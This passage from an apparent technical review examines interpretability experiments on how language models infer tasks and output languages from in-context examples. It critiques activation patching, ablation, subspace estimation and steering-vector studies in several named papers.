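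Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison after replacing the answers in the examples with random, unrelated tokens. The clean and corrupted states had a similarity of 0.77 in the subspace, 0.63 in the full space and 0.47 in the complement. They interpret this as robustness to noisy examples. But a representation of the relation inferred from the examples ought to change if the examples no longer show any relation. Some of the similarity may come from what the two prompts share, such as the query.

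Finally, they measured how precisely the examples determine the coordinates in the subspace. For each of eight relations, they ran 50 sets of examples and subtracted the coordinates for the query alone. The results for different sets moved closer together as the number of examples rose from one to four, and changed less from four to ten. This would happen if the model were estimating a few hidden numbers, but also if it were assigning more probability to one of 34 relations it has already learned.

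### A subspace for word meanings

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same patching formula but finds its subspace without using the answers. The main task is a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description and names the object. A prompt might contain "a small guitar having four strings ⇒ ukulele" and "a small very thin pancake ⇒ crepe", and end with "dried grape ⇒". The descriptions come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. Llama-3.1 70B, the largest model tested, named 74.6% of the objects correctly after one example and 88.0% after 24.

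An earlier study from the same group, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), took its representations from the second-to-last layer. To find out where such representations first appear, Xu and colleagues collected the last-position states for many queries at every layer and found the directions that account for 95% of the variation. These directions changed quickly from layer to layer until about layer 36 to 40 of 80, and overlapped strongly after that. The number of directions needed also rose sharply in the middle layers, so the model seems to spread its information over more dimensions there.

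They then used generalised canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) on layers 38 to 79. Suppose layer 40 places *raisin*, *crepe* and *ukulele* at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, and layer 60 places them at 1, 2 and 3 along a different one. GCCA treats the two directions as the same shared coordinate. More formally, let each row of X_ℓ be one query's state at layer ℓ, after subtracting the average over queries. The method looks for a table G of shared coordinates and a matrix W_ℓ for each layer that minimise

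sum over layers of ‖G − X_ℓW_ℓ‖²

where the columns of G have length 1 and are perpendicular. The projector for a layer is then P_ℓ = W_ℓW_ℓᵀ, with the columns of W_ℓ made perpendicular and of length 1.

To choose the number of coordinates, Xu and colleagues shuffled the queries separately within each layer, so that *raisin* at one layer was paired with *ukulele* at another. They did this 500 times and kept the coordinates whose agreement between layers exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. In Llama-3.1 70B, they kept about 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions, and this number barely varied across five runs.

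This "conceptual subspace" is much larger than Tang and colleagues' concept subspace, and it is large relative to the data. After centring, one state for each of 1,854 objects can vary in at most 1,853 dimensions, so the subspace covers at least 64% of the dimensions the objects could fill. The permutation test identifies coordinates shared between layers beyond chance, but it doesn't determine the minimum number the model needs.

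The centring subtracts the states' average, which also removes any shift they all share. A vector that carries only the rule, "name the thing described", would produce such a shift, because the rule is the same for every query. Xu and colleagues therefore fit their subspace to differences between objects. Patches can still transfer any part of a shared shift that lies in the subspace, but the method is not designed to find it.

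### Restoring, removing and isolating the subspace

Xu and colleagues corrupted the prompts in three ways, using mismatched descriptions in the examples, mismatched words in the examples, or a different query. They then patched the clean value of the conceptual subspace into the corrupted run at one layer at a time:

| What they corrupted | Highest recovery | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 90.9% | about 40 |
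| Words in the examples | 87.8% | about 40 |
| The query | 98.2% | about 42 |

Random subspaces of the same dimension did far worse. These percentages are based on the log probability of the correct word, so they aren't comparable with Tang and colleagues' recovery rates, which are based on accuracy. Suppose a corruption lowers a word's probability from 0.60 to 0.006, a factor of 100. Recovering 90% of that gap on the log scale multiplies the lowered probability by 100^0.9, or about 63, bringing it to 0.38. That closes 63% of the gap in the probability itself.

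When the examples were corrupted, recovery declined after the middle layers and dropped sharply at layer 79. Patching the whole state would bring recovery close to 100% near the end of the network, so in later layers some of what the examples contribute must lie outside the conceptual subspace. When the query was corrupted, recovery persisted into much later layers and was still 82.2% at layer 78, as expected for a subspace fitted to differences between queries.

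Individual attention heads show a similar order. When the examples were corrupted, the heads that mattered were mainly in layers 17 to 40. Up to about layer 38, they attended mostly to the examples, and they wrote more strongly into the conceptual subspace than other heads. After about layer 40, attention shifted to the query. Xu and colleagues conclude that the earlier heads construct the subspace and later layers use it.

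To test necessity, they deleted the subspace from a clean run and kept only the complement:

h_new = (I − P)h

This hurt the model much more than deleting a random subspace. At its strongest, around layers 44–45 and 77–78, it lowered the log probability of the correct word by more than 1, which with natural logarithms means a fall to less than 37% of the original probability. But performance did not collapse. For the opposite test, isolation, they kept only the subspace and deleted the complement:

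h_new = Ph

Performance stayed close to normal at most layers and dropped only in the last few. Discarding 86% of the dimensions at one layer therefore reduced performance less than discarding the other 14%.

Both edits affect only the last position at a single layer. Later heads can still read the examples and the query from other positions and restore some of the missing information, so at layer 40 the edits are milder tests than they may seem. Xu and colleagues suggest that redundancy or compensating pathways explain the partial effect of ablation.

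Redundancy alone can make a component look decisive when it is patched and unnecessary when it is ablated. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simple model where the contributions of several components, called carriers, add up to a score. Patching a carrier changes the score by the difference between the carrier's values in the two runs, while ablating it changes the score by its value in a single run.

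Suppose two carriers of the answer each contribute 3 in a clean run and −1 in a corrupted one, and the model gives the right word whenever the total is positive. The totals are 6 and −2. Patching one carrier into the corrupted run gives 3 − 1 = 2, which restores the right word. Deleting one carrier from the clean run leaves 3, so the answer is still right, though with a smaller margin. Khemais ablates by editing a model's weights, and Xu and colleagues by editing its activations, but both remove a term from the sum. If the conceptual subspace and its complement both carry the answer, we would expect roughly the pattern Xu and colleagues found.

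The conference version of their paper, *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, calls the subspace "a functional mediator of inference". The patching and ablation results support that description, but not the stronger claim that the model depends on the subspace alone. Xu and colleagues think the model relies more robustly on the subspace when prompts are long, because isolating the subspace then worked deeper into the network. But ablating the subspace did less harm when the prompt had more examples, which means the complement did better by itself and suggests less reliance on the subspace.

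### Moving a meaning between prompts

Xu and colleagues also tested whether meanings are arranged the same way inside the subspace when the prompt contains different examples. They learned a rotation that aligns the subspace from one set of examples with the subspace from another. To turn *ukulele* into *raisin*, they computed the difference between the states for these two objects with the first set, rotated it, and added it to the state for *ukulele* with the second set. They tested this on objects they had not used to learn the rotation.

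At layer 44, the edit changed the difference in log probability between the two words by 17.1 on average. With natural logarithms, this multiplies the odds of *raisin* over *ukulele* by more than 20 million. At layer 78, the change was still 10.4. With many examples, the edit worked nearly as well as a patch within a single prompt, and far better than one in a random subspace. This is strong evidence that the model uses the coordinates consistently across prompts. But the edit transfers the difference between two objects while the task stays the same, so unlike Tang and colleagues' swaps, it doesn't show that the subspace can impose a new rule.

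The broad pattern of results held for four tasks from Todd and colleagues: antonyms, capitals, the countries of landmarks, and the US states of national parks. It was less clear in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-3B, random subspaces often did as well as the conceptual subspace or better. Xu and colleagues conclude that small models rely on more diffuse representations, but the dimensions suggest a simpler contributing cause:

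| Model | Residual stream | Conceptual subspace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 1,221 | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 1,245 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% |

On average, a random subspace of that size also contains this share of any change, measured by squared length. In Qwen2.5-3B, a random patch copies three-quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted states, so it would be surprising if it had little effect. The control is much harder to beat in the small models, so differences between models could come from this, from how they represent the task, or from both.

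Xu and colleagues also varied the subspace dimension in Llama-3.1 70B from 64 to 2,048. Patches restored more with every increase, while random subspaces restored far less at every dimension. The 2,048-dimensional subspace restored more than the one chosen by the permutation test, although its structure was less consistent between prompts.

### Comparing the two designs

| | Tang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
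|---|---|---|
| What varies in the data | 34 relations and their subjects | 1,854 objects under one rule |
| How they choose the subspace | Covariance with answer vectors | Agreement between layers |
| Dimension in the main model | 68–73 of 4,096 | about 1,180 of 8,192 |
| Where patching works best | Late layers; tested at 30 of 32 | Around layer 40 of 80 |
| Controls of equal dimension | Random; unrelated task | Random |
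| Tests of sufficiency | Patching and relation swaps | Patching, isolation and transfer |
| Tests closest to necessity | Noise | Ablation |

Both studies include Llama-3-8B, where one method finds about 70 dimensions and the other 1,245. Both numbers could be right, because distinguishing 34 relations may take far fewer dimensions than distinguishing 1,854 objects, and the two methods have different cutoffs. The dimension count therefore depends on the task and the estimator, and doesn't measure how many dimensions the model uses for in-context learning overall. Joshi and colleagues make a related point about interpretability in general, that an experiment can only narrow the explanations down to a set that its interventions can't tell apart.

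The choice of layer affects what a successful patch can show. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that restoring a behaviour requires restoring only a cross-section of the circuit, because everything upstream of the restored states no longer matters. At layer 30 of 32, nearly the whole computation is upstream. A patch at layer 40 of 80 leaves half the network to turn the inserted state into a word, so it is better evidence that the state holds something later layers use. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, find that representations of in-context tasks concentrate at middle depths in 12 pretrained models, earlier than the layer where Tang and colleagues measure theirs.

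Tang and colleagues have better controls and a more relevant manipulation, since they change the relation while keeping the subject the same, but Xu and colleagues have better evidence on necessity. Neither study includes the reverse patch, in which the subspace takes its corrupted value in an otherwise clean run. Deleting a subspace sets it to zero, a value it may never have in normal use, and noise can push it to extreme values. Relation swaps are closer to the reverse patch, but they insert a competing relation, so they can't show what the model would do if the subspace specified no relation.

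## Choosing an output language from examples alone

Output language is a useful rule to study because it can change while the meaning of the answer stays the same. Given *dog*, a model should answer *chien* after examples with French answers and *perro* after examples with Spanish ones. With factual relations, changing the rule also changes the meaning of the answer, as when the relation switches from a country's capital to its official language.

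A model may answer in French because it inferred the language from pairs such as "water → eau", because the prompt named the language, or because a researcher steered it by editing its activations. The model has to work out the rule from examples only in the first case. Evidence from one case may not apply to the others. Davidson and colleagues found that models use mostly different attention heads for examples and instructions, and steering can work by putting the model in a state that neither kind of prompt produces.

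### French against Spanish

Tang and colleagues tested whether a model could infer the output language from examples alone. They took English words with their French and Spanish translations from the MUSE bilingual dictionaries. They kept a word only if each translation was a single token in Llama-3, the two translations did not overlap, and neither was very short or ambiguous. Every prompt used the same layout of words and arrows, with no language label such as "Fr:" or "Es:".

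The baseline was the model's accuracy at producing the French words when its examples were in the competing language, and it was essentially zero. Unlike a prompt with shuffled French answers, a Spanish prompt contains correct translations and gives no hint of French, so a patch has to change only the choice of language.

Llama-3-8B translated 73.0% of words correctly after French examples and 72.0% after Spanish ones. As with facts, patching the whole state worked only in later layers, and Tang and colleagues again chose layer 30 of 32. Using the same estimator and 98% cutoff, they selected 92 of the 4,096 dimensions, although one number is enough to encode a choice between two languages.

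They then repeated the patching and swap tests they had used on facts. In the patching test, they counted correct French answers after patching from the French run into the competing run. In the swap test, they counted how often the model followed the inserted rule in each direction of the swap.

| Part replaced | French accuracy | Recovery rate | Override, French to Spanish | Override, Spanish to French |
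|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 52.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Concept subspace | 29.6% | 40.5% | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| Complement | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The complement has 4,004 dimensions but has almost no effect in either test, so the size of the edit can't explain the subspace's effect. However, the subspace achieves over 90% of the whole-state effect in the swaps but 56% in the patching test.

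One possible reason is that the tests count different things. Accuracy requires the correct French word, whereas an override requires a prediction that follows the inserted rule. If any answer in the right language counted as an override, a patch could often cause one without producing the correct word. Tang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the subspace carries most of the language's identity but lexical, calibration or decoding factors outside it also affect accuracy.

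This explanation is incomplete. Overriding the whole state gives almost the model's normal accuracy in each language, as expected if only correct words counted. In that case, patching from a French run into a Spanish one is the same edit as swapping from Spanish to French, so the two tests should give the same result. But even with the whole state replaced, the score is 52.6% in one test and 72.0% in the other.

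The figures reported as recovery rates (72.0%, 40.5% and 1.0%) may really be accuracies. All three are multiples of half a percentage point, as accuracies on 200 queries would be, while the reported accuracies next to them are not. If they are accuracies, the whole-state results would match between the patching test and the equivalent swap, but the subspace would still do about 25 points worse in the patching test. Tang and colleagues describe no difference in procedure that would account for this. The subspace clearly carries a substantial part of what makes the model answer in French instead of Spanish, but we can't tell from these numbers how large a part. Unlike the experiment on facts, this one also has no control using a random or unrelated subspace of equal dimension.

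### Moving the language without the word

Tang and colleagues used the same query in both runs and patched at layer 30, which is close to the output. A successful patch could therefore have transferred the word *chien* itself rather than the choice of language. One way to distinguish these is to use prompts that differ in both word and language, and see which one the patch transfers.

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) shows how Llama 2 7B represents an output language that the prompt names. Each line of the prompt has the form *English: "ant" - Français: "fourmi"*, which states the output language as well as demonstrating it. The experiment therefore does not test whether the model can infer the language from unlabelled pairs.

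In the main experiment, one prompt gave five examples of German-to-Italian translation and asked for the translation of a word meaning, for example, *book*. The other gave five French-to-Chinese examples and asked for the translation of a word with a different meaning, such as *lemon*. Dumas and colleagues copied the whole state at the last position from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

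| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | What the patch moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | *lemon* in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | *lemon* in Italian (*limone*) | The language |
| 17–31 | *book* in Italian (*libro*) | The language and the word |

The middle row is the most important because the Italian prompt asked for *book*, so the copied state can't have supplied the answer *limone*. The copied state made the model answer in Italian, and the model took the meaning "lemon" from the prompt it was answering. This is much better evidence for a separate language state than a patch at layer 30, which would have moved both the language and the word.

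A further test supports the first row. Dumas and colleagues copied states from a prompt that kept the layout but paired random words in random languages, leaving no rule to infer. Copying them in layers 0 to 11 did not reduce the model's accuracy on the Chinese translation. Through layer 11, the state at the last position seems to hold information about the layout but none about the translation task.

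Dumas and colleagues also transferred a word's meaning without transferring its language. They patched the state at the last token of the word to be translated, where the model represents that word, in a starting layer and every layer after it. When the starting layer was anywhere from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for *book*.

To find out whether this representation of *book* depends on the input language, Dumas and colleagues averaged it over five prompts with different input and output languages. Averaging made the correct Chinese word more likely. If the model had a separate code for each language's word, the average would have been a mixture that no translation mechanism was suited to. Averaging over five prompts with the same language pair did not help, so the improvement came from combining languages and not just from reducing noise. They compare this to a majority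 vote, in which a poor representation of the word in one language matters less.

Both sets of patches copied whole states, so they show that language and meaning can vary independently across layers and positions, but not that either occupies a small subspace. Dumas and colleagues point out that two perpendicular subspaces, one for language and one for meaning, would allow this independence, but they don't estimate these subspaces.

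The two steps are also less clearly ordered in other models. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, patches that transferred only the language had a smaller effect, which suggests that these models compute the language and the word at overlapping depths. This matters for Tang and colleagues' result because they used Llama 3 8B. Dumas and colleagues also cite a study of multilingual factual recall that found the opposite order. Researchers could test for a compact language rule more directly by patching a small subspace in these middle layers, using unlabelled prompts that ask for different words.

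### Separate heads for language and meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for the attention heads involved in translation when the prompt does not name the languages. Each prompt contained five example translations of whole sentences, marked only "Q:" and "A:". They studied translation between English and ten other languages, in both directions, in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

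They split translation into two subtasks, choosing the right language and preserving the meaning, and designed a corrupted prompt for each. To remove the language information, they kept the translations correct but put them in a mixture of other languages. To remove the correspondence in meaning, they replaced each translation with an unrelated sentence in the right language. If the task were translating English into French, the first kind of prompt might pair the English sentences with correct Spanish, Hindi and Japanese translations, and the second would pair them with unrelated French sentences.

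Lasnier and colleagues found the heads for each subtask using Todd and colleagues' indirect effect, with log probabilities in place of probabilities. They measured it at the position in the correct translation where predictions from the clean and corrupted prompts differed most. Measuring at the first token usually identified similar heads, which makes sense for the language subtask, since the first word of a French sentence often shows that it is French.

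Only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in all 20 translation directions. A single example was enough to identify them. The heads for language ("language heads") were mostly different from those for meaning ("translation heads"), but the two sets overlapped more than chance would predict. The Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.13 for the top 5% of each kind. If each set had 100 heads, they would share about 23, compared with about 5 for random sets.

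To test whether these heads are sufficient, Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over clean prompts. They then gave the model a new prompt containing one sentence, with no examples or instruction, and added each average to the residual stream at that head's layer for every token the model generated. In Gemma-3-12B, steering about 1% of the heads of each kind produced translations nearly as good as those from a prompt that named the languages, but steering only one kind gave poor translations.

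Lasnier and colleagues also combined language vectors from one translation direction, such as English to French, with meaning vectors from another. The language vectors determined the output language, and the meaning vectors worked about equally well whichever direction they came from. The main exception was Wolof, which the model translates badly anyway. The output of the top translation head was similar across most directions, with cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9. The output of the top language head was usually similar only across directions with the same target language, apart from a few related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese.

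Part of the language signal may directly make French words more likely. When Lasnier and colleagues multiplied the top language head's average output by the unembedding matrix in a smaller Gemma model, the highest-scoring tokens for English-to-French prompts included *French*, *Quebec*, *à* and *pour*. The same procedure on the top translation head gave tokens from many languages, and these were much the same across translation directions.

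Lasnier and colleagues tested necessity with prompts that named both languages, so the model did not have to infer the output language from examples. When they set the top 1% of language heads to zero with English as the source, Gemma-3-12B could not keep to the target language and switched languages within a sentence. Removing translation heads reduced quality more gradually. With English as the target, the model still wrote English without its language heads, but quality fell sharply without its translation heads. They suggest that English is the model's default after training mostly on English text, so it needs the language heads mainly to override that default. Removing random heads did much less damage.

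The heads found with unlabelled examples therefore also matter when the prompt names the language. This is compatible with the results of Davidson and colleagues, who found some shared heads. Choosing an output language may be one of the steps that both kinds of prompt have in common.

Lasnier and colleagues give the clearest evidence about inference from examples among the studies of output language, because their first corruption removes the consistent target language but keeps the translations correct. They find that the language signal involves only a few heads, but they don't measure how many dimensions it needs. A few heads can together write into hundreds of dimensions.

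### Steering a model towards a language

Other researchers have looked for language in the residual stream as a whole, without first selecting heads. The simplest method subtracts the average state for English text from the average state for the same text in another language:

v = average of (state for the text in French − state for the text in English)

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, computed such vectors by averaging over all the tokens in each text. Their prompts contained six English examples of a task, followed by a question in another language. They added a multiple of the vector at one layer, intending to make the representations passed to later layers more like those of examples in the question's language. On average, this worked best when they applied the vector only to the tokens of the English examples.

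They scored whether the answer was right, not which language the model chose. The examples in the mathematics tasks also contained English reasoning. The results are therefore about steering, as measured by how well the model solves problems across languages. The next table gives average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | English examples | English examples + vector | Examples in the question's language |
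|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (mathematics) | 61.0% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| MSVAMP (arithmetic) | 65.8% | 68.6% | 70.1% |

The gains are 4.9, 2.9 and 2.8 percentage points. On MGSM, French gained 8.3 points, while Spanish fell from 77.4% to 76.2%. Japanese did not change because Kirtane and Huang left it unsteered after no setting improved its accuracy on the validation questions. All the MGSM accuracies fit a test set of 84 questions per language, so the Spanish loss is probably a single question. Results for individual languages are too noisy to support strong conclusions, but when Kirtane and Huang repeated the experiment with different examples and samples, the average gain on MGSM was 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 7.8.

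Only part of this gain comes from the language. On MGSM, a random vector of the same length raised the average from 61.0% to 62.4%, the vector of the most distant language raised it to 62.1%, and the vector of the closest language raised it to 63.6%. Kirtane and Huang chose the layer, strength and token positions separately for each language, and such a search can find settings in which even a random vector helps. About 70% of the gain remains after subtracting the random vector's share.

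The vectors reflect relationships between languages. When Kirtane and Huang computed them from the same set of parallel sentences, the closest pairs were Hindi with Urdu and Catalan with Galician. But averages over whole prompts can reflect any difference between texts in two languages, such as script or tokenization, so the direction may not be the one through which examples like "water → eau" set the output language.

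*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) steers the output language. Its prompt is an instruction to translate an English sentence into "a target language", with no language named and no examples, so the edit has to determine which language the model uses.

The researchers looked for individual coordinates of the residual stream instead of directions that combine many of them. From just 50 sentences, they computed average states for a target language and selected the 400 coordinates that differed most from a reference. In one version, the reference was the same text at an intermediate layer. In the other, it was the English translation at the final layer. They then overwrote these coordinates at one layer and left the rest unchanged:

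h_new(i) = α × average final-layer value of coordinate i in the target language

It is surprising that this works, because the basic architecture gives single coordinates no special status, as Elhage and colleagues' point about rotation implies. It works well in some models and badly in others. The table shows averages over French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. BLEU, computed only for outputs in the right language, measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

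| Model | Right language (intermediate-layer reference) | BLEU | Right language (English reference) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 91.1% | 18.3 | 92.6% | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.9% | 16.7 | 96.3% | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9% | 20.7 | 76.8% | 10.0 |
| Aya 23 8B | 55.6% | 16.5 | 61.7% | 17.3 |

The English reference gave much worse results in Llama 3.1, which the researchers think may be due to settings they had tuned on Llama 2. Neither version was reliable in Aya, a model trained to be multilingual, and both produced Chinese in only 22.8% of cases.

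Better control over the language also came with somewhat worse translations. The better of two earlier methods, which edits individual neurons in the feed-forward networks, made Llama 2 7B use the right language less often than the new method did (72.3%), but its translations were better when it succeeded, with a BLEU score of 21.8. Within the new method, overwriting more coordinates also improved control and reduced BLEU.

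The drop in performance seemed larger in question answering. In Llama 2 7B, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 51.1 for English answers without steering and about 20 for steered answers in German, Spanish or Chinese. In the 13B model, it was 68.2 without steering and 26 to 27 with it. Part of this gap arises because the unsteered model can copy an English answer from the passage, while the steered model also has to translate it.

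The word "sparse" also needs qualification. In a 4,096-dimensional model, 400 coordinates are almost 10% of the state and over four times as many as Tang and colleagues' 92 dimensions. The researchers chose 400 to maximise performance, but in Llama 2 7B, 50 coordinates gave a combined score for language and quality of 13.6, compared with 15.8 for 400. They compared their method with neuron editing but not with overwriting 400 random coordinates.

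Different languages share many of the coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, French and Spanish share 152 of their 400 coordinates, and Chinese and Japanese share 193, whereas two random sets of 400 would share about 39. The model therefore does not seem to use a separate set of coordinates for each language, and some of the difference between French and Spanish must lie in the values of the coordinates they share.

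Both kinds of steering show that later layers respond to a fairly simple language signal, but not that a few French examples produce it. One could test this by checking whether such examples change the same direction or coordinates, and whether setting these to the values they take after Spanish examples makes the model answer in Spanish.

### Does the model work in English internally?

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* starts from the popular idea that models trained mainly on English process other languages through English-like states and convert the result near the end. For example, if a model translates *citron* from French into Chinese, its intermediate layers might first represent the answer as *lemon*. Researchers call this intermediate language the model's latent language.

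Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state as if it were the final one. In Llama 2, English words often score highly at intermediate layers even when neither language in the prompt is English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with two other methods on the same states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages, to see whether they give the same answer.

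The first alternative, the tuned lens, uses a trained correction at each layer to predict the final state, then applies the unembedding. The second models the states for each language as a cloud of points and finds the cloud that a new state most resembles, without using the vocabulary.

The methods disagreed systematically. The logit lens showed much more English than the tuned lens or the geometric method, which both tended to favour the languages in the prompt. The geometric method also showed languages mixing earlier in the network. In OLMo-2 and Apertus, the two models studied during training, the geometric method and the vocabulary-based method rarely agreed on the dominant language at any stage.

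Each method has a weakness that could explain its result. The logit lens assumes that the unembedding is meaningful for states it doesn't normally receive. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final state, so it may detect the output language in layers where that language isn't yet determined. The geometric method is trained on the language of the input text, but a state can resemble those from other French text without leading to French output. Nobody can observe the latent language directly, so Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, if any.

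Even the logit lens can show intermediate words from the target language, written in Latin letters, rather than English. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used it on Llama 2 7B while the model translated *door* from French into Hindi. In layers 20 to 29, pieces of the Hindi word *darwaza* sometimes appeared in Latin letters before the model produced them in Hindi script. They saw similar intermediate forms in several other languages and models. They avoided the tuned lens because its training might hide such forms.

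Bayazit and colleagues' three methods all read states without changing them, so they provide only correlational evidence about how the model chooses its output language. The researchers did not test interventions, whose results might agree with one of the methods or with none. In Dumas and colleagues' patching experiment, the copied state changed the answer from Chinese to Italian and kept its meaning. This result doesn't depend on whether the model represented that meaning in an English-like form along the way.

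## Whether the subspace holds the rule or the answer

When two runs share a query, a patch at a late layer may transfer the answer instead of the rule. Suppose the query is *dog*, and copying part of a state from a run with French examples into one with Spanish examples makes the model answer *chien*. The model would give this answer whether the copied part represented "answer in French" or only the word *chien*.

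This problem affects all the main patching results of Tang and colleagues, because their paired runs share a query or subject and the patch comes just two layers before the end. They also fit the subspace to the unembedding vectors of the correct answers. *Tokyo* and *Nairobi* have different unembedding vectors, so the fit keeps any part of the state that distinguishes them, even though Tang and colleagues say that their method suppresses details about individual subjects.

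An experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how closely the subspace follows the answer. They started with ten relevant examples and gradually replaced them with examples from unrelated domains. Within the subspace, they measured how closely the state's direction matched the unembedding vector of the correct answer. This alignment fell along with accuracy (correlation 0.787). They conclude that irrelevant examples rotate the inferred task vector. But their reference direction comes from the answer to the query, not from the relation. When the query is *France*, we would expect a state that held the answer to point towards *Paris*, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a state that held only "capital of".

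### Counting the directions

The size of the subspace is another clue to whether it holds the rule or the answer. Tang and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their method and the dimensions they report.

If the relevant part of the state held only the rule, it would be the same for every query about capitals, and the 34 relations would give 34 points. Those points could differ along at most 33 directions, and the two points for French and Spanish along only one. But the procedure selected about 70 directions for the relations and 92 for the two languages.

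The cross-covariance matrix C, from which they compute the subspace, shows where the extra directions come from. Let h be the state for one prompt and y its answer vector. For each relation, let p be its share of the prompts, and let h̄ and ȳ be the averages of h and y. Then:

C = sum over relations of p h̄ȳᵀ + average over prompts of (h − h̄)(y − ȳ)ᵀ

The sum over relations has rank at most 34, or 33 after subtracting the overall averages. For two languages, the limits are 2 and 1. Any further directions must come from the last term, which is zero unless the state varies with the answer within one relation. This happens if the state after "Japan →" points towards *Tokyo* and the state after "Kenya →" points towards *Nairobi*.

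Sampling noise can also make the last term differ from zero, but with more data the dimension for the relations fell only to 61 or 62, still well above 33. Tang and colleagues do not report this check for the two languages, so noise may account for more of the 92.

Given the count, the subspace very likely has room for answers, but the patches may not depend on that part of it. The extra directions could be the weaker ones, which the 98% cutoff includes even if they have little effect. One could test this by patching only the 33 directions that separate the relations' average states, or only the single direction that separates French from Spanish. If these patches worked nearly as well as patching the full subspace, the rule would be the better explanation for the effect.

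### Evidence for the rule

Two results seem to support the view that the subspace holds the rule. Prompts cluster there by relation whether the examples use arrows, questions or full sentences, and their coordinates stabilise as the number of examples grows.

The clustering shows that the subspace does not simply record the prompt's layout. It is weaker evidence against the subspace holding the answer, because answers to the same relation resemble each other. Capitals are all cities, so internal states that held only the names of capitals would probably cluster too. Tang and colleagues also used the same subject-answer pairs in every layout, so we would expect very high similarity between layouts whether the subspace held the rule or the answer.

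A better comparison would use the same answer under different relations. For example, *French* can be a country's official language or a person's native language. If the subspace holds the rule, the state for *French* as an official language should be closer to the state for *Japanese* as an official language than to the state for *French* as a native language. If it holds the answer, the two *French* states should be closer to each other.

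The evidence that the coordinates settle has a similar weakness. For the relation "official language", the states after one example varied widely between sets of examples, then quickly converged as the number of examples grew. For "created in", the centre of the group also moved a long way. This shows that the subspace responds to evidence from the examples. But the states could also converge if the subspace held the answer, because different sets of examples for one relation should lead the model to the same answer for a given query, and more examples should make it more confident in that answer. Tang and colleagues subtract the coordinates for the query alone, which doesn't remove an answer that the model reaches only with examples. If the remaining shift were the same for *Japan* as for *Kenya*, the rule would be a much better explanation, but they don't report that comparison.

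### Reading a function vector as words

Function vectors avoid much of this ambiguity because averaging over different queries mostly removes any particular answer, such as *chien*. The French vector could still contain a general preference for French words rather than a rule for translating.

To test this, Todd and colleagues applied GPT-J's unembedding to the vectors. Many vectors decoded to words of the right type. The top five tokens for the capitals vector were *Moscow*, *Bangkok*, *Paris*, *London* and *Madrid*, and those for the plurals vector included *cards* and *helmets*. The antonym vector gave words related to reversal, such as *negate* and *counterpart*. But the vectors for French, German and Spanish decoded mostly to meaningless symbols and fragments of words.

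They then tested whether the decoded words were enough to make a working vector. They optimised one new vector to match the original vector's decoded probabilities for the top 100 tokens, and a second to match them for all of the roughly 50,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy after they added each vector to prompts without examples.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
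|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top words alone rarely restore the effect, though they restore much of it for capitals. The French vector rebuilt from all tokens works almost as well as the original, but this doesn't show that the original encodes a list of French words. Fifty thousand scores are more than enough to determine the direction of a 4,096-dimensional vector, so closely matching all of them should nearly reproduce it. The rescaling step before the unembedding removes information about the vector's length, which may explain some of the drop in performance on other tasks.

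More direct evidence comes from the words that become likelier when the vector is added to a prompt. With the query *South Africa*, the capitals vector raised the log probability of "Pret", the start of *Pretoria*, by 4.7. If the logarithms are natural, "Pret" became about 110 times as likely, while *London*, which appears in the vector's own decoding, became less than four times as likely. With *Syria*, the same vector favoured *Damascus*. The French vector failed to make GPT-J translate *wolf* correctly, but it raised the log probability of "lou", the start of *loup*, by 6.3. A fixed list of words could not favour a different answer for each query, so the later layers must combine the vector with the query.

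The layers where the vectors work also fit this explanation. Todd and colleagues find that function vectors lose much of their effect in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 when added after about layer 20 to 25 of 40. In the 80-layer version, the sharp drop comes after layer 48. A rule inserted too late has too few layers left to carry it out. Tang and colleagues' whole-state patches, however, become strongly effective only after layer 21 of 32. The models differ, but we would expect this pattern if function vectors carry rules and late patches carry answers.

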